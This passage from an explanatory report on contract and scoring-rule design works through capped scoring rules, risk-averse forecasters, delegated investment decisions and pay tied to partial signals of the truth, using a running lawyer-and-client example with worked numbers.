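A client may therefore save money by paying to remove either problem. In the balanced example, it would pay up to 0.047 to watch the lawyer work or to have an expert read the file. It could also occasionally hire a second lawyer to repeat the search. If the second lawyer were certain to find the same documents and reach the same probability, the client could pay a fixed wage and punish any disagreement. With a severe enough punishment, the client would rarely have to pay for a second search, but two lawyers who could talk to each other might agree on a report without opening the file.

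## What is the best payment rule when the bonus is capped?

In earlier sections, the principal wants to buy a particular experiment for as little money as possible. Some principals instead want to get as much research as they can from a limited reward. For example, a lecturer who asks students to mark each other's homework can reward careful marking with grade points, which cost the lecturer no money but cannot exceed full marks. A government agency may have a fixed budget for forecasts and have to return what it does not spend.

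*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020), written with homework grading in mind, requires every payment to lie between 0 and 1, whatever the agent reports and whatever turns out to be true. The agent can carry out one given investigation or none, so the shortcuts from earlier sections are no longer available. The best rule is the one that gets the agent to investigate at the highest possible cost, which means maximizing the amount by which investigating raises the agent's expected pay.

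The calculations for the lawyer are again this report's own. Research now costs the lawyer money instead of utils, and the client can pay a bonus of at most 1.

### Rules that reward honest forecasts

A scoring rule is *proper* if agents can never raise their expected pay by reporting a probability they do not believe. The quadratic rule pays 1 − (r − x)² for a report r, where x is 1 if the claim is sound and 0 if it is not. This rule is proper for a risk-neutral agent.

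Savage (1971) showed that every proper rule comes from a convex curve, H(p), which gives the expected pay of an honest agent whose belief is p. The payments for a report of p come from a straight line that touches H at p and never rises above the curve, just as the payments for unverifiable findings came from tangents to L(p) + c(p).

The value of research to a risk-neutral agent is then the average of H over the possible results, minus H at the prior. Under the quadratic rule, this is 0.0625 for the balanced experiment and 0.07 for the lopsided one.

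### A kink at the prior

Li and colleagues prove that the best curve is a V with its kink at the prior. Any convex H can be replaced with two straight lines joining its points at 0, the prior and 1. Because H is convex, it never rises above these lines, so the replacement never lowers the agent's expected pay after research, and it leaves expected pay without research unchanged. The payments also stay within their limits, because the new lines are no steeper than the old curve at its ends.

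A V has only two lines, so the agent chooses between two bets. In the balanced experiment, the client pays the lawyer 1 for correctly predicting the claim's outcome and 0 otherwise. Research raises the lawyer's chance of being right from 1/2 to 3/4, so a risk-neutral lawyer would accept a research cost of up to 0.25, four times the limit of 0.0625 under the quadratic rule. Li and colleagues show that if the best rule supports a cost of c, the quadratic rule supports at least c², so the quadratic rule does as badly in this example as it can.

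For the lopsided experiment, the prior is 0.2, and one best rule pays 1 for saying "more likely than we thought" if the claim is sound and 0.25 for saying "less likely" if it is unsound. Wrong calls earn nothing. A lawyer who has not opened the file expects 0.2 from either bet, so evidence in either direction makes one of them better. The highest acceptable cost is

(0.125 × 0.7) ÷ 0.8 = 0.109

The numerator is the chance of a damning file times how much it raises the probability. The denominator is the larger of the prior and one minus the prior.

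The client needs to know only the prior to write this rule, but the lawyer's report affects the payment only by being above or below that prior. If the prior is 0.2, a lawyer who believes 0.9 earns the same by reporting 0.3. This does no harm if the investigation has only two possible results, because the client can still tell which one occurred. If there are more, Li and colleagues suggest mixing in a small amount of a rule that makes reporting the exact truth strictly best, which hardly weakens the incentive to investigate.

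The best rule changes more when there are several questions. Suppose a homework has ten parts, each equally likely to be right or wrong, and careful reading settles each part with probability 1/10. Reading raises the student's expected score by only 0.05 if the lecturer averages ten separate scores, but by 0.33 if the student may choose, after reading, which part counts. The second gain is larger because the student has a 65% chance of settling at least one part. Li and colleagues find that the disadvantage of averaging can grow in proportion to the number of parts.

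### How risk aversion distorts reports

A rule that is proper for a risk-neutral agent may reward a risk-averse one for hiding what they know. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who believes a project will succeed with probability 0.75. The quadratic rule, multiplied by 100, pays an honest analyst 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. A report of 0.5 pays 75 whether or not the project succeeds, so a sufficiently risk-averse analyst prefers to report 0.5.

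Liu and Saona work with exponential utility, −e^(−θz) for an amount of money z, where θ measures risk aversion. With the largest bonus as the unit of money, θ = 1 gives the same preferences as the function 1 − e^(−x) used for the lawyer earlier. Such an analyst still prefers the truth to a report of 0.5, and does so until θ reaches about 2.3. But the best report is neither of these. At θ = 1 it is 0.68, which pays 89.6 or 54.1. In general, an analyst with belief q chooses the report r that solves

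ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(r/(1 − r)) + θ(2r − 1)

so any risk aversion at all pulls the report towards 1/2.

In *A Truth-Serum for Non-Bayesians*, Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) tested a correction for this problem in the laboratory. Participants stated, as a percentage, how likely various statements were to be true, such as that snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861. Such an answer alone does not show whether a participant is unsure or playing safe, so participants also reported on events with known probabilities. If someone reports 68% for an event that has a 75% chance, a later report of 68% about the snow probably also means 75%. This correction does not depend on a particular theory of how people treat risk, and Offerman and colleagues concluded from the experiment that it is feasible.

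The correction works poorly for reports of exactly 50%, because some people give that answer for a range of moderate beliefs. Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2011) proposed adding a fixed amount to one of the payments, so that different beliefs again lead to different reports.

### The best rule for a risk-averse agent

A client who knows the lawyer's utility function can prevent the distortion instead of correcting it afterwards. Liu and Saona replace each payment s with

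A = e^(−θs)

An agent with exponential utility wants to minimize the average of the transformed payment A. A rule is therefore proper for this agent exactly when the transformed payments come from lines that touch a concave curve from above. Savage's condition is the same, except that the curve is convex and the lines touch it from below. The best curve is an inverted V with its peak at the prior, for the same reason as before. Its slopes and height depend only on the prior and θ, so the client does not need to know how informative the investigation is.

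With a prior of 1/2, the paper's formula gives slopes of ±(1 − e^(−θ)) and a peak of (1 + e^(−θ))/2. At θ = 1, these are ±0.632 and 0.684. The line for low reports starts at 0.684 − 0.316 = 0.368, or e^(−1), which corresponds to a payment of 1 if the claim is unsound. It ends at 0.684 + 0.316 = 1, which corresponds to a payment of 0 if the claim is sound. The line for high reports does the reverse. The terms cancel in the same way at every θ, so the best rule is still to pay 1 for a right call and 0 for a wrong one.

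The table shows this rule's value to the lawyer in the balanced experiment. Each value is a *certainty equivalent*, the sure payment the lawyer would find just as good as the bet.

| Risk aversion (θ) | Guessing | Calling after research | Highest acceptable cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.380 | 0.643 | 0.263 |
| 5 | 0.137 | 0.273 | 0.136 |

Research is worth slightly more to a moderately risk-averse lawyer than to a risk-neutral one, because a guess with a 50% chance of the bonus is riskier than an informed call with a 75% chance. At θ = 1, risk takes 0.120 off the value of the guess but only 0.107 off the value of the informed call. Research therefore raises the lawyer's expected pay by 0.25 and reduces the loss from risk by 0.013. This reduction is largest at a θ of about 0.8 and disappears at about 1.7. A very risk-averse lawyer thinks mostly about the one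 time in four when the informed call is wrong, so neither bet is worth much.

In the previous section, which compared the client's costs with a fixed wage, risk aversion only raised those costs. Here the lawyer compares two gambles. If the client also offered a sure 0.5 for saying "I don't know", a risk-neutral lawyer would still accept a cost of 0.25, but the lawyer with θ = 1 would accept no more than 0.143.

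Risk aversion matters more in the lopsided experiment because it also changes the best rule. Under the rule that pays 1 or 0.25 for right calls, a lawyer with θ = 1 will do the research only if it costs at most 0.087. If the client adds 0.75 to both bets whenever the claim is unsound, "less likely" pays 1 if the claim is unsound and 0 if it is sound, while "more likely" pays 1 if it is sound and 0.75 if it is not. Like the free payments described earlier, this addition does not change what research is worth to a risk-neutral lawyer. For the lawyer with θ = 1, Liu and Saona's formula then lowers the 0.75 to 0.643. With both changes, the highest acceptable cost rises to 0.151.

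That is well above the risk-neutral figure of 0.109. Under the new rule, the lawyer usually earns the full bonus, and the main reason to do research is to reduce the risk of earning nothing. A lawyer who says "less likely" without doing the research earns nothing 20% of the time, but research lowers that to under 9%. Under the old rule, right calls usually earned only 0.25, and the main reason to do research was a small chance of earning 1.

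### Betting on more than two states

When there are more than two states, Li and colleagues let the agent design the bet. The agent may ask for any payment between 0 and 1 in each state, as long as the bet's expected value under the prior is within a set budget. After the research, the agent asks for full payment in the state whose probability has risen by the largest factor, then in the state with the next largest factor, and so on until the budget runs out.

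In the earlier example of three equally suspect suppliers, a lawyer with a budget of 1/3 can bet the full bonus on one supplier. The search that leaves one supplier at 0.8 and the others at 0.1 is worth 0.8 − 1/3 = 0.467 to a risk-neutral lawyer. With a budget of 2/3, the lawyer can bet on two suppliers, but the search is worth only 0.9 − 2/3 = 0.233. The ranking reverses if the search can only prove one supplier innocent and leaves the other two equally suspect. That search is worth 0.167 with the smaller budget and 0.333 with the larger one. So the prior is no longer enough to choose the payment rule, and the client also has to know what kind of evidence the search produces.

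For a risk-averse agent, Liu and Saona apply the same scheme to the transformed payments and limit the average of those payments at the prior. The search that clears one supplier is then worth 0.453 at θ = 1 with the larger budget, because it raises the chance of the bonus from two-thirds to one. Liu and Saona leave open how to find the best limit in general.

### Paying in chances of a prize

A client who does not know how risk-averse the lawyer is has few options with ordinary payments. Liu and Saona prove that, with two states, a rule whose payments depend on the report can be proper at every degree of risk aversion only if it pays one fixed amount when the state reported as more likely occurs and a lower fixed amount otherwise. (There is slightly more freedom in choosing the payments for reports of complete certainty.) The client then learns only which state the lawyer thinks is more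 likely.

The alternative is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize. Under the quadratic rule, the honest analyst would receive a 93.75% chance of the prize if the project succeeds and a 43.75% chance if it fails. The experimenter can arrange this by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and paying the prize if the forecast's squared error is below that number. An honest analyst wins 81.25% of the time, and one who reports 0.5 wins 75%. Because the only possible outcomes are the prize and nothing, anyone who follows expected utility and wants the prize prefers the better chance, however risk-averse they are.

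This repairs the reporting but does not remove any risk, since the sure payment of 75 has become a 75% chance of 100. How much research the prize will buy still depends on risk aversion. The bonus for a right call in the balanced experiment is already a fixed prize, and in the table, moving from a 50% to a 75% chance of it can be worth 0.263 or 0.136, depending on θ.

Lotteries can also waste money. Liu and Saona's transformation replaces each chance of winning with the sure payment that the agent values equally, which gave the 0.643 in the lopsided example. A client who paid that lawyer with a 75% chance of 1 would spend 0.107 more on average for the same research. The extra expense does not matter to the lecturer awarding grade points, but it matters to anyone who could keep the savings.

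### When the client does not know the prior

A V-shaped payment rule with its kink in the wrong place may give no incentive to do research. Suppose the client sets the kink at 1/2, but the lawyer initially puts the probability of soundness at 0.2, and research will move it to either 0.15 or 0.4. The lawyer will report "probably unsound" in both cases, so the rule gives the lawyer no reason to investigate.

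Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge*, study a principal who knows only a set of possibilities for the agent's prior and investigation, and look for the rule with the largest worst-case gain. If the principal knows the prior but not the investigation, the V is still best. If the principal doesn't know the prior either, and the set of possibilities is finite, some curve made of straight segments is best, and the principal can find it with a linear program.

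They compared rules in a simulation with a cap on the agent's expected pay. The agent's signal reveals the truth a quarter of the time and is otherwise a random draw from the prior, which may be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.99. The smallest gain over all these priors was 0.0149 under their computed rule, 0.0094 under the logarithmic rule, 0.0024 under the quadratic rule and zero under a V at 1/2. (The logarithmic rule pays according to the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what actually happened. It has no lower limit, so it could not satisfy a cap on every payment.)

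When the signal revealed the truth only one time in forty, the logarithmic rule did better than the computed one (0.00028 versus 0.00006). The computed rule is optimal only for the grid of priors Chen and Yu used to compute it. For priors between grid points, weak evidence can leave the agent on a single straight segment, where learning earns almost nothing.

### When the client wants an accurate number

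The V-shaped rule rewards an agent for learning on which side of the prior the truth lies. In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020) study a principal who wants an accurate probability. Their agent must estimate the probability that a coin lands heads, which could be anything between 0 and 1. The agent can first toss the coin as often as they like, at a fixed cost per toss, and stops when another toss is no longer worthwhile. A V-shaped rule with its kink at 1/2 would serve this principal poorly, because an agent who is sure that the coin favours heads has no reason to learn whether the probability is 0.7 or 0.9.

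What keeps the agent tossing is the curvature of H near the current estimate. If the coin's true bias is p and each toss costs a small amount c, the number of tosses is approximately

√( p(1 − p) × H″(p) ÷ 2c )

The principal therefore has to spread a limited amount of curvature over all the biases the coin might have. Neyman and colleagues require that an agent who learns the bias exactly earns 1 on average, and find the unique smooth rule that minimises the average error when tosses are cheap. At a cost of 0.0001 per toss, their formula gives an average error of about 0.024 under this rule, with errors about 3% larger under the logarithmic rule and 10% larger under the quadratic rule. The choice of rule matters much less here than it did for the balanced experiment, where the V supported four times the cost. It also matters less than the cost of tossing, though that cost has to fall to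 a sixteenth to halve the error.

In *Incentivizing Information Acquisition*, Wu (2026) studies an agent who forecasts a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, and chooses how precise the forecast will be. The principal wants the most precise forecast it can get with a fixed budget and has no use for leftover money. For normally distributed errors and most other common distributions, the best rule pays the whole budget if the forecast is within some distance of the truth and nothing otherwise. Wu proves this for every cost function and every attitude to risk. Risk aversion does not affect this result because Wu measures the cost of research in units of utility and the agent receives either the full prize or nothing.

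The forecaster works less if the distance allowed between forecast and truth is too large or too small. Suppose errors are normally distributed, the effort needed for a standard error of one degree has a disutility of 0.484 times the utility of the prize, and halving the standard error doubles that disutility. If the forecast must be within one degree of the truth, the forecaster chooses a standard error of one degree. If two degrees are allowed, the forecaster can put in less effort, and the standard error rises to 1.3 degrees. Allowing only 0.7 degrees has almost the same effect, because extra precision now adds less to the chance of winning. At half a degree, the forecaster makes no effort.

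In Wu's solution for normal errors, the best distance is never less than one standard error, so the forecaster wins at least 68% of the time. In the example, the forecaster wins exactly that often and keeps a surplus worth 0.2 of the prize. The principal could shorten the distance and still find a willing forecaster, but the forecasts would be worse.

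## What changes when the agent also makes the decision?

Fund managers and chief executives usually research investments and also choose among them, so their pay has to motivate them both to research carefully and to choose as their employer would want. In *Delegation of Investment Decisions, and Optimal Remuneration of Agents*, Lindbeck and Weibull (2020) model an investor who can monitor neither the agent's effort nor what the agent learns. They point out that the investor could equally well keep the decision and ask the agent for advice, since the agent has the same information and the same pay either way.

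Much of the theory of paid opinions therefore still applies, with the decision taking the place of the report. But as in Gromb and Martimort's main model, the client may never learn the truth about a project that does not go ahead.

The calculations for the lawyer are again this report's own and use the quadratic cost. The lawyer is risk-neutral unless otherwise stated, has an outside option of zero, and cannot be paid less than zero.

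### Paying an agent to do nothing

Suppose the client lets the lawyer decide whether to sue. The prior is 1/2. The client gains 3 by suing on a sound claim, loses 3 by suing on an unsound one, and never finds out whether a dropped claim was sound. The cheapest way to get a search that ends at l or h is to pay nothing for a lost suit and

for a successful suit: 2 × (h − l)

for dropping the claim: h² − l²

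To get the lawyer to run the balanced experiment, the client must pay 1 for a successful suit and 0.5 for dropping the claim. If the client paid only 0.25 for dropping it, the lawyer would sue on every claim without doing any research, because suing without research earns 0.5 on average and research would add less to the lawyer's expected fee than it costs.

The client does best by paying the lawyer 1.07 for a successful suit and 0.51 for dropping the claim. The lawyer then stops searching when the probability of winning reaches 0.21 or 0.74, and the client nets 0.131. Compared with dropping the claim, the lawyer gains 0.56 if the suit succeeds and loses 0.51 if it fails, although the client's gain and loss are equal. The lawyer therefore prefers to sue whenever the probability of winning is above 0.476, while the client's threshold is 0.5.

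This tilt arises because pay cannot fall below a floor. The client can penalize a lost suit more heavily only by paying more for dropping claims, which also makes winning less attractive by comparison. Lindbeck and Weibull find the same asymmetry with the entropy cost. In their simplest project, an investment of 1 is equally likely to double or to disappear. The best contract for a risk-neutral agent pays 0.110 for not investing, 0.240 if the investment doubles and nothing if it fails. Relative to not investing, the agent therefore gains 0.130 from success and loses 0.110 from failure. They add that firing can be a more effective threat than reduced pay if it damages the agent's career, because the harm can then exceed the lost salary.

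Share options do much worse. Lindbeck and Weibull observe that a manager with a fixed wage and options would invest without researching the project first, because investing could raise the manager's pay but not lower it.

### Why the floor does not always lead to risk

Malcomson (2010) argues in *Do Managers with Limited Liability Take More Risky Decisions?* that owners know about a manager's limited liability when they design the contract, and can allow for it. He therefore considers it incomplete to blame reckless decisions at banks on bonuses combined with limited liability, as many people did after the 2008 financial crisis.

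If the manager needed no encouragement to do research, the owner could pay a fixed wage plus a tiny share of the return. Such linear pay makes a risk-neutral manager rank decisions as the owner does. To motivate research, however, the share has to be larger, and the fixed wage must keep total pay above the floor even after the worst outcome. The owner can usually motivate research more cheaply with nonlinear pay that rewards outcomes that are more likely when the manager has done the research. How this affects the risk the manager takes depends on which outcomes those are.

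In Malcomson's example, a manager bids to supply a buyer without knowing the most the buyer would pay. A high bid earns more if it wins but is more likely to lose. If research tends to reveal an upper limit on what the buyer will pay, informed managers bid low more often than uninformed ones, so a low winning bid is a sign of research. Rewarding low winning bids leads managers to bid more cautiously than the owner would with the same information, so a risk-neutral manager looks risk-averse to an outsider. If research instead tends to reveal a price that the buyer will certainly accept, high winning bids are the sign of research, and the contract encourages riskier bids.

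### A share, a payment for the state and a distortion

In Malcomson's model, the manager chooses only whether to do the research, and the contract then distorts the decision. A manager who can choose any experiment may respond to the contract by doing different research. Clark and Reggiani study such an agent and show that pay under every Pareto optimal contract, meaning one where neither party can be made better off without hurting the other, consists of a share of output, a payment that depends on the state, and a distortion.

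A client choosing whether to sue or drop a claim illustrates what each part of the contract does. Suppose the claim has a prior probability of 0.4 of being sound, the client gains or loses 2.5 by suing, and it now learns the truth even about dropped claims. It could pay the lawyer 30% of whatever the claim makes or loses, plus 0.75 whenever the claim is unsound. The second payment raises the lawyer's pay after a lost suit to zero and, like the free payments described earlier, doesn't change the lawyer's choices. The lawyer therefore receives 0.75 for a right decision and nothing for a wrong one. The lawyer stops researching when the probability that the claim is sound reaches 0.125 or 0.875, and the client nets 0.031 on average. No other contract under which the lawyer and client agree about when to sue gives the client more.

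But a lawyer who reads nothing can drop every claim under this contract, be right 60% of the time, and collect 0.45 on average. The client can make idleness less attractive by paying 0.83 for rightly suing and only 0.65 for rightly dropping a claim. That equals the sum of

29.6% of output

0.65 if the claim is unsound

0.09 for suing

The last payment is the distortion. An idle lawyer now expects only 0.39, and the client's net gain rises to 0.056. The search ends at 0.07 or 0.81, so the lawyer gathers more evidence before dropping a claim and less before suing. The distortion changes only the research, because the client would still make the same decision as the lawyer after either result.

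With two states and two decisions, every contract can take this form. In larger problems, Clark and Reggiani find that the distortion depends only on the decision if and only if research has the entropy cost. With other costs, it may also depend on the state. Some payments are already at the floor, so the principal cannot lower them to make particular mistakes less likely. It adjusts other payments instead, in a way that depends on how the cost formula links different parts of the research. Clark and Reggiani also find that the agent's share of output grows with the range of experiments it can choose from.

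### When the principal gains from a risk-averse agent

Clark and Reggiani's distortion can also insure a risk-averse agent. A fee for dropping a claim, for example, can both motivate research and insure the lawyer. Suppose again that the client has a prior of 1/2 and never learns about dropped claims, and that the lawyer's utility is the square root of pay. The client offers 1 util for a successful suit and nothing for a lost one. If the client adds 0.25 utils for dropping a claim, the lawyer sues blindly and receives 1 util half the time, which costs the client 0.5 in money. If the client adds 0.5 utils instead, the lawyer runs the balanced experiment. The client then pays 0.25 in money half the time and 1 three-eighths of the time, again 0.5 in total. The client pays nothing extra for the research because the larger fee makes suing blindly less tempting and the lawyer's pay less variable.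 Malcomson, in *Principal and expert agent*, likewise identifies a precise sense in which distorting decisions reduces the risk a risk-averse agent bears.

Lindbeck and Weibull find that the principal may even earn more by hiring a risk-averse agent than a risk-neutral one. The table shows their results for the investment that doubles or disappears. Both agents could earn 0.1 elsewhere, and each loses 0.05 utils for every unit of entropy their research removes. The risk-averse agent's utility is the logarithm of pay.

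| | Risk-neutral agent | Risk-averse agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for not investing | 0.110 | 0.087 |
| Pay if the investment fails | 0 | 0.039 |
| Pay if the investment doubles | 0.240 | 0.123 |
| Principal's expected profit | 0.249 | 0.394 |

A principal who could learn the truth for free, but still had to pay an agent 0.1, would earn 0.4, so a principal who hires the risk-averse agent earns close to the maximum. Lindbeck and Weibull attribute this to the fact that losing income hurts this agent more, which partly makes up for the limit on penalties. The risk-neutral agent can lose only 0.110 utils by making a bad investment, about twice the cost of a unit of research. The risk-averse agent's pay falls from 0.087 to 0.039, a loss of 0.81 utils, or 16 times that cost.

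That comparison favours the risk-averse agent in another way. At an income of 0.1, one util of logarithmic utility is worth only about 0.1 in money, so the same research costs this agent about a tenth as much in money as it costs the risk-neutral one. If research cost the risk-averse agent 0.5 utils per unit, the two costs would be equal at that income. By this report's calculation, the principal's profit would then be about 0.30. Hiring the risk-averse agent would still be more profitable, but the advantage would be about two-thirds smaller.

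### Bad outcomes that nobody investigates

Most investments can go wrong to different degrees. Under Lindbeck and Weibull's best contracts for a risk-neutral agent, pay is zero for every return below some cutoff and rises more and more slowly above it. In one of their examples, a gain of 400% earns the agent only 1.7 times as much as a gain of 50%.

Kishore and Ravi (2024), in *Ignoring The Left Tail*, ask what an agent learns under such a contract. The agent chooses between a safe asset and an unfamiliar one, such as a new financial product, and can study any part of the unfamiliar asset's range of cash flows in as much detail as it likes. If the agent receives nothing for any cash flow below the cutoff, it gains nothing by learning whether a bad outcome would be mild or disastrous, so it is equally likely to choose the unfamiliar asset in either case.

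In a numerical example, the safe asset returns 6, the unfamiliar one may return anything from 0 to 10 with equal probability, and research costs 0.2 per unit of entropy removed. The agent is paid nothing for any cash flow below 6.57, and so does not distinguish between a cash flow of 0, which is far worse than the safe asset's, and one of 5.9, which is only slightly worse. Measured by the entropy removed, a principal doing its own research would learn 0.84 times as much about cash flows below 6 as about those above, while the agent would learn only 0.45 times as much.

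The agent still has a reason to learn whether the cash flow will be above the cutoff, because it earns a wage for choosing the safe asset and would lose that wage by backing a bad project. But it neglects how bad the outcome might be. Similarly, a lawyer who earns nothing from a lost suit has a reason to ignore the chance that the client will also have to pay the other side's costs. If the agent's pay had no floor, the principal could solve this problem by selling the agent the project.

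Kishore and Ravi suggest that this explains why well-paid professionals bought products such as collateralised debt obligations, which bundle loans, without understanding how badly they could fail. They cite evidence that managers in the securitisation business did not know about the problems in the housing market. Overoptimism would also fit that evidence. A study could distinguish the two explanations by testing whether managers with more to lose from a disaster knew more about the risk.

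### Learning from the deals that others made

Suppose the client that gains or loses 3 by suing also learns the truth about dropped claims. It can then pay the lawyer for dropping a claim only if the claim was unsound. Its best contract pays 1 for any right decision, the lawyer fully resolves every question, and the client nets 0.5 instead of 0.131. The lawyer also no longer prefers suing to dropping a claim at even odds. When only a lawsuit reveals the truth, the client has a reason to favour lawsuits beyond the money they make, because it can make the lawyer's pay for suing depend on whether the claim was sound.

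Keppo and Li (2025), in *Three Tiers and Thresholds*, argue that private equity and venture capital firms often learn about the deals they turn down, for instance when a competitor invests or the company later goes public. In their model, a junior employee chooses how accurately to assess a company and then recommends investing or passing. The best contract needs at most three levels of pay, one of which is zero. If the good and bad cases mirror each other and higher returns are always stronger evidence of a good company, a single bonus is enough. The firm pays it when the employee recommended investing and the return was very high, or recommended passing and the return was very low. The employee earns nothing for middling returns because they are weak evidence of whether the recommendation was right.

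They compare this with paying the employee a fixed share of what the firm earns. A safe investment returns 1. A risky one returns 0, 1 or 2, averaging 1.4 if the company is good and 0.6 if it is bad. The company is equally likely to be good or bad.

| | Share of earnings | Bonus for extreme returns |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the share or bonus | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| Accuracy of the assessment | 75% | 100% |
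| Firm's average return | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Average pay | 0.092 | 0.1 |
| Net return | 1.008 | 1.1 |

Keppo and Li describe the improvement in the net return as roughly 9%. But the firm could earn 1 with no research, so the employee's work is worth 0.1 to the firm under the bonus and only 0.008 under the share. Most of what the firm pays under the share is a twelfth of the money it would have earned anyway.

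They also prove that the best contract never does more than twice as well as the best linear one. This is weaker support for profit sharing than it sounds, because the proof only compares the best contract with paying the employee nothing and investing without research. The result would hold even if sharing profits never motivated anyone.

Keppo and Li report that a firm loses almost nothing if it cannot observe the deals it passes up. As in Gromb and Martimort's model, a small chance of learning the truth is enough if the bonus can be large. If the lawyer's client pursued a random 1% of the claims the lawyer wanted to drop, the bonus for each of these that proved unsound would have to be 100 times as large.

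### Research followed by hidden work

An executive who chooses a project often has to carry it out too, and the employer may see neither the research nor the work. Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022), in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, let the agent choose from a menu of contracts after the research and before the work. The agent's choice reveals what it found, as the lawyer's choice of bet did, so any such menu is equivalent to a proper scoring rule. In the ordinary effort problem, which involves no research, one contract always does as well as a menu. With research, the principal never needs more than one contract for each possible finding, and it can calculate the cheapest menu with a linear program.

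In their example, a television company hires a producer who can pay for market research before choosing between two scripts. The research has a 70% chance of finding that subscribers prefer shows with a woman in the lead. The company pays the producer according to whether the show is a hit.

| Chance of a hit | Subscribers prefer a woman lead | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| Script A | 80% | 40% |
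| Script B | 50% | 30% |

Script A costs the producer more, and the company wants it only if subscribers prefer a woman lead. Papireddygari and Waggoner do not specify the costs, so suppose that script A costs 0.2 more than script B and the research costs 0.01. With a single contract, the company has to pay 0.714 for a hit, an average of 0.464. It can instead offer a choice of two contracts, one paying 0.667 for a hit and the other paying 0.333 for a flop. If the research favours script A, the producer takes the first contract and makes A. Otherwise, the producer takes the second and makes B. The average payment falls to 0.443.

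If the research costs more than 0.035, no single contract works. The producer skips the research and makes script B if the bonus for a hit is small, or script A if it is large. The menu still works if the research costs 0.04, as long as the payment for a flop rises to 0.476. But it relies on the producer having only these two scripts. A producer who could make a show that was certain to fail would do no research and take the payment for a flop.

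## What can pay depend on when the truth is never fully revealed?

The contracts described so far rely on the client reading the file or eventually learning whether the claim was sound. Suppose the client can do neither and never sees anything else connected with the claim's soundness. The lawyer's pay can then depend only on the report, and however large the bonuses and fines, the lawyer can make the best-paid report without doing any research. Whitmeyer and Zhang call this case hopeless.

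A client that learns the truth but cannot prove it to a court is better off. Whitmeyer and Zhang report that Kleiner and Whitmeyer show how to approximate the usual contracts if the client can afford large payments. The agent occasionally learns almost everything, and the client pays a penalty if this shows that the client probably lied.

When the truth is never fully revealed, the client needs something else to compare the report with. The figures in this section are this report's own unless the text credits a source. The figures for the lawyer and the scout use the quadratic cost.

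### An early sign of the truth

In *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, Xia (2025) considers a firm that hires a consultant to predict the long-term profitability of a new product. The truth will take years to emerge and the consultant wants to be paid sooner, so the fee depends on the consultant's report and on early sales. The consultant is risk-neutral, can choose any experiment, and cannot be paid less than zero. Xia also assumes that the consultant can learn about early sales only by learning about the product.

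For the lawyer's client, the early sign might be a preliminary ruling by a judge who favours 70% of sound claims and 30% of unsound ones. The client pays the lawyer a prize if the report agrees with the ruling. To get the balanced experiment, the client must still make a right report worth 0.5 more on average than a wrong one, whether or not the claim is sound. A right report wins the prize 70% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time, so the prize has to be 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25. The lawyer receives 0.75 on average, twice as much as when the client learns the truth.

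The average payment rises quickly as the ruling becomes less reliable. The client pays 2.6 on average if the judge is right 55% of the time, and 12.6 if the judge is right 51% of the time. But Xia proves that with two states, any informative signal, however weak, lets the principal induce any feasible experiment.

The price is high because the lawyer's pay cannot be negative. If the client could fine the lawyer, it could pay 0.5625 when the report and the ruling agree and collect 0.6875 when they do not. The average payment would then be 0.0625, the first-best price. Xia shows more generally that if the agent is risk-neutral and there is no limited liability, every experiment the principal can induce costs only the first-best price.

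Fines help less if the lawyer is risk-averse, a case that Xia leaves out. With square-root utility and an outside option high enough to keep every payment positive, the risk in the balanced experiment costs the client 0.375, eight times as much as when pay depends on the truth. A lawyer who settles the question completely would bear no risk if pay depended on the truth, but here still loses the bet three times in ten because the judge is wrong that often.

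With more than two states, some research may be impossible to buy at any price. One of Xia's examples has three states, which could be levels of a product's quality, and three signals, which could be levels of its early sales. The probabilities are as follows.

| Product | Low sales | Medium sales | High sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 59% | 41% | 0% |
| Middling | 29% | 41% | 29% |
| Great | 0% | 41% | 59% |

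A middling product has the same distribution of sales as a product that is equally likely to be poor or great, even though each kind of product has its own most likely level of sales. So however the firm ties pay to sales for a given report, the consultant's expected pay if the product is middling is halfway between the expected pay if it is poor and the expected pay if it is great. The firm therefore cannot reward the consultant for finding out whether a product is middling or extreme.

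The cost function determines how much more the agent must earn in each state from one report than from another. Under Xia's general condition, the principal can induce the experiment if some set of payments creates those differences when averaged over the signals that each state produces. Such payments always exist if no row of the table is a weighted sum of the other rows.

### Which signals are better

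Suppose the client could instead choose a lenient judge, who favours 80% of sound claims and 50% of unsound ones. Neither judge is more informative for every purpose. At a prior of 1/2, an unfavourable ruling from the lenient judge lowers the probability that the claim is sound to 0.286, compared with 0.3 for the even-handed judge. But Xia, the source of these numbers, shows that basing pay on the even-handed judge's ruling always costs the client less, whatever the research costs and whichever experiment the client wants.

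The proof uses likelihood ratios. A ruling's ratio is its probability if the claim is sound divided by its probability if the claim is unsound. The even-handed judge's ratios are 2.33 for a favourable ruling and 0.43 for an unfavourable one, a difference of 1.90. The lenient judge's are 1.6 and 0.4, a difference of 1.2. When the ratios are inverted, the differences are 1.90 for the even-handed judge and 1.875 for the lenient one. With two states and two possible signals, one source is at least as cheap as another for every purpose if and only if both of its differences are at least as large as the other's.

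The differences measure how much incentive the client gets for the money it wastes on wrong reports. To reward correct reports on sound claims, the client pays for strong reports that the judge confirms. But the judge also favours some unsound claims, so a lawyer who wrongly calls one of those claims strong is also paid. The first difference is the extra reward the client can create for a correct report on a sound claim, per unit it pays on average for a wrong report on an unsound one. The second difference is the same with sound and unsound claims swapped.

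A strict judge favours 50% of sound claims and 20% of unsound ones. The strict judge's differences are 1.875 and 1.2, which are the lenient judge's figures in reverse order. Neither judge is always better than the other. The table shows the expected price of each running example when pay cannot fall below zero.

| Pay depends on the report and | Balanced | Lopsided |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.375 | 0.72 |
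| The even-handed judge | 0.75 | 1.32 |
| The lenient judge | 0.88 | 1.61 |
| The strict judge | 0.88 | 1.46 |

The strict judge is cheaper for the lopsided experiment because most of the claims in it are unsound. The lenient judge favours half of them, so the client often pays for wrong reports.

### Paying for someone else's decision

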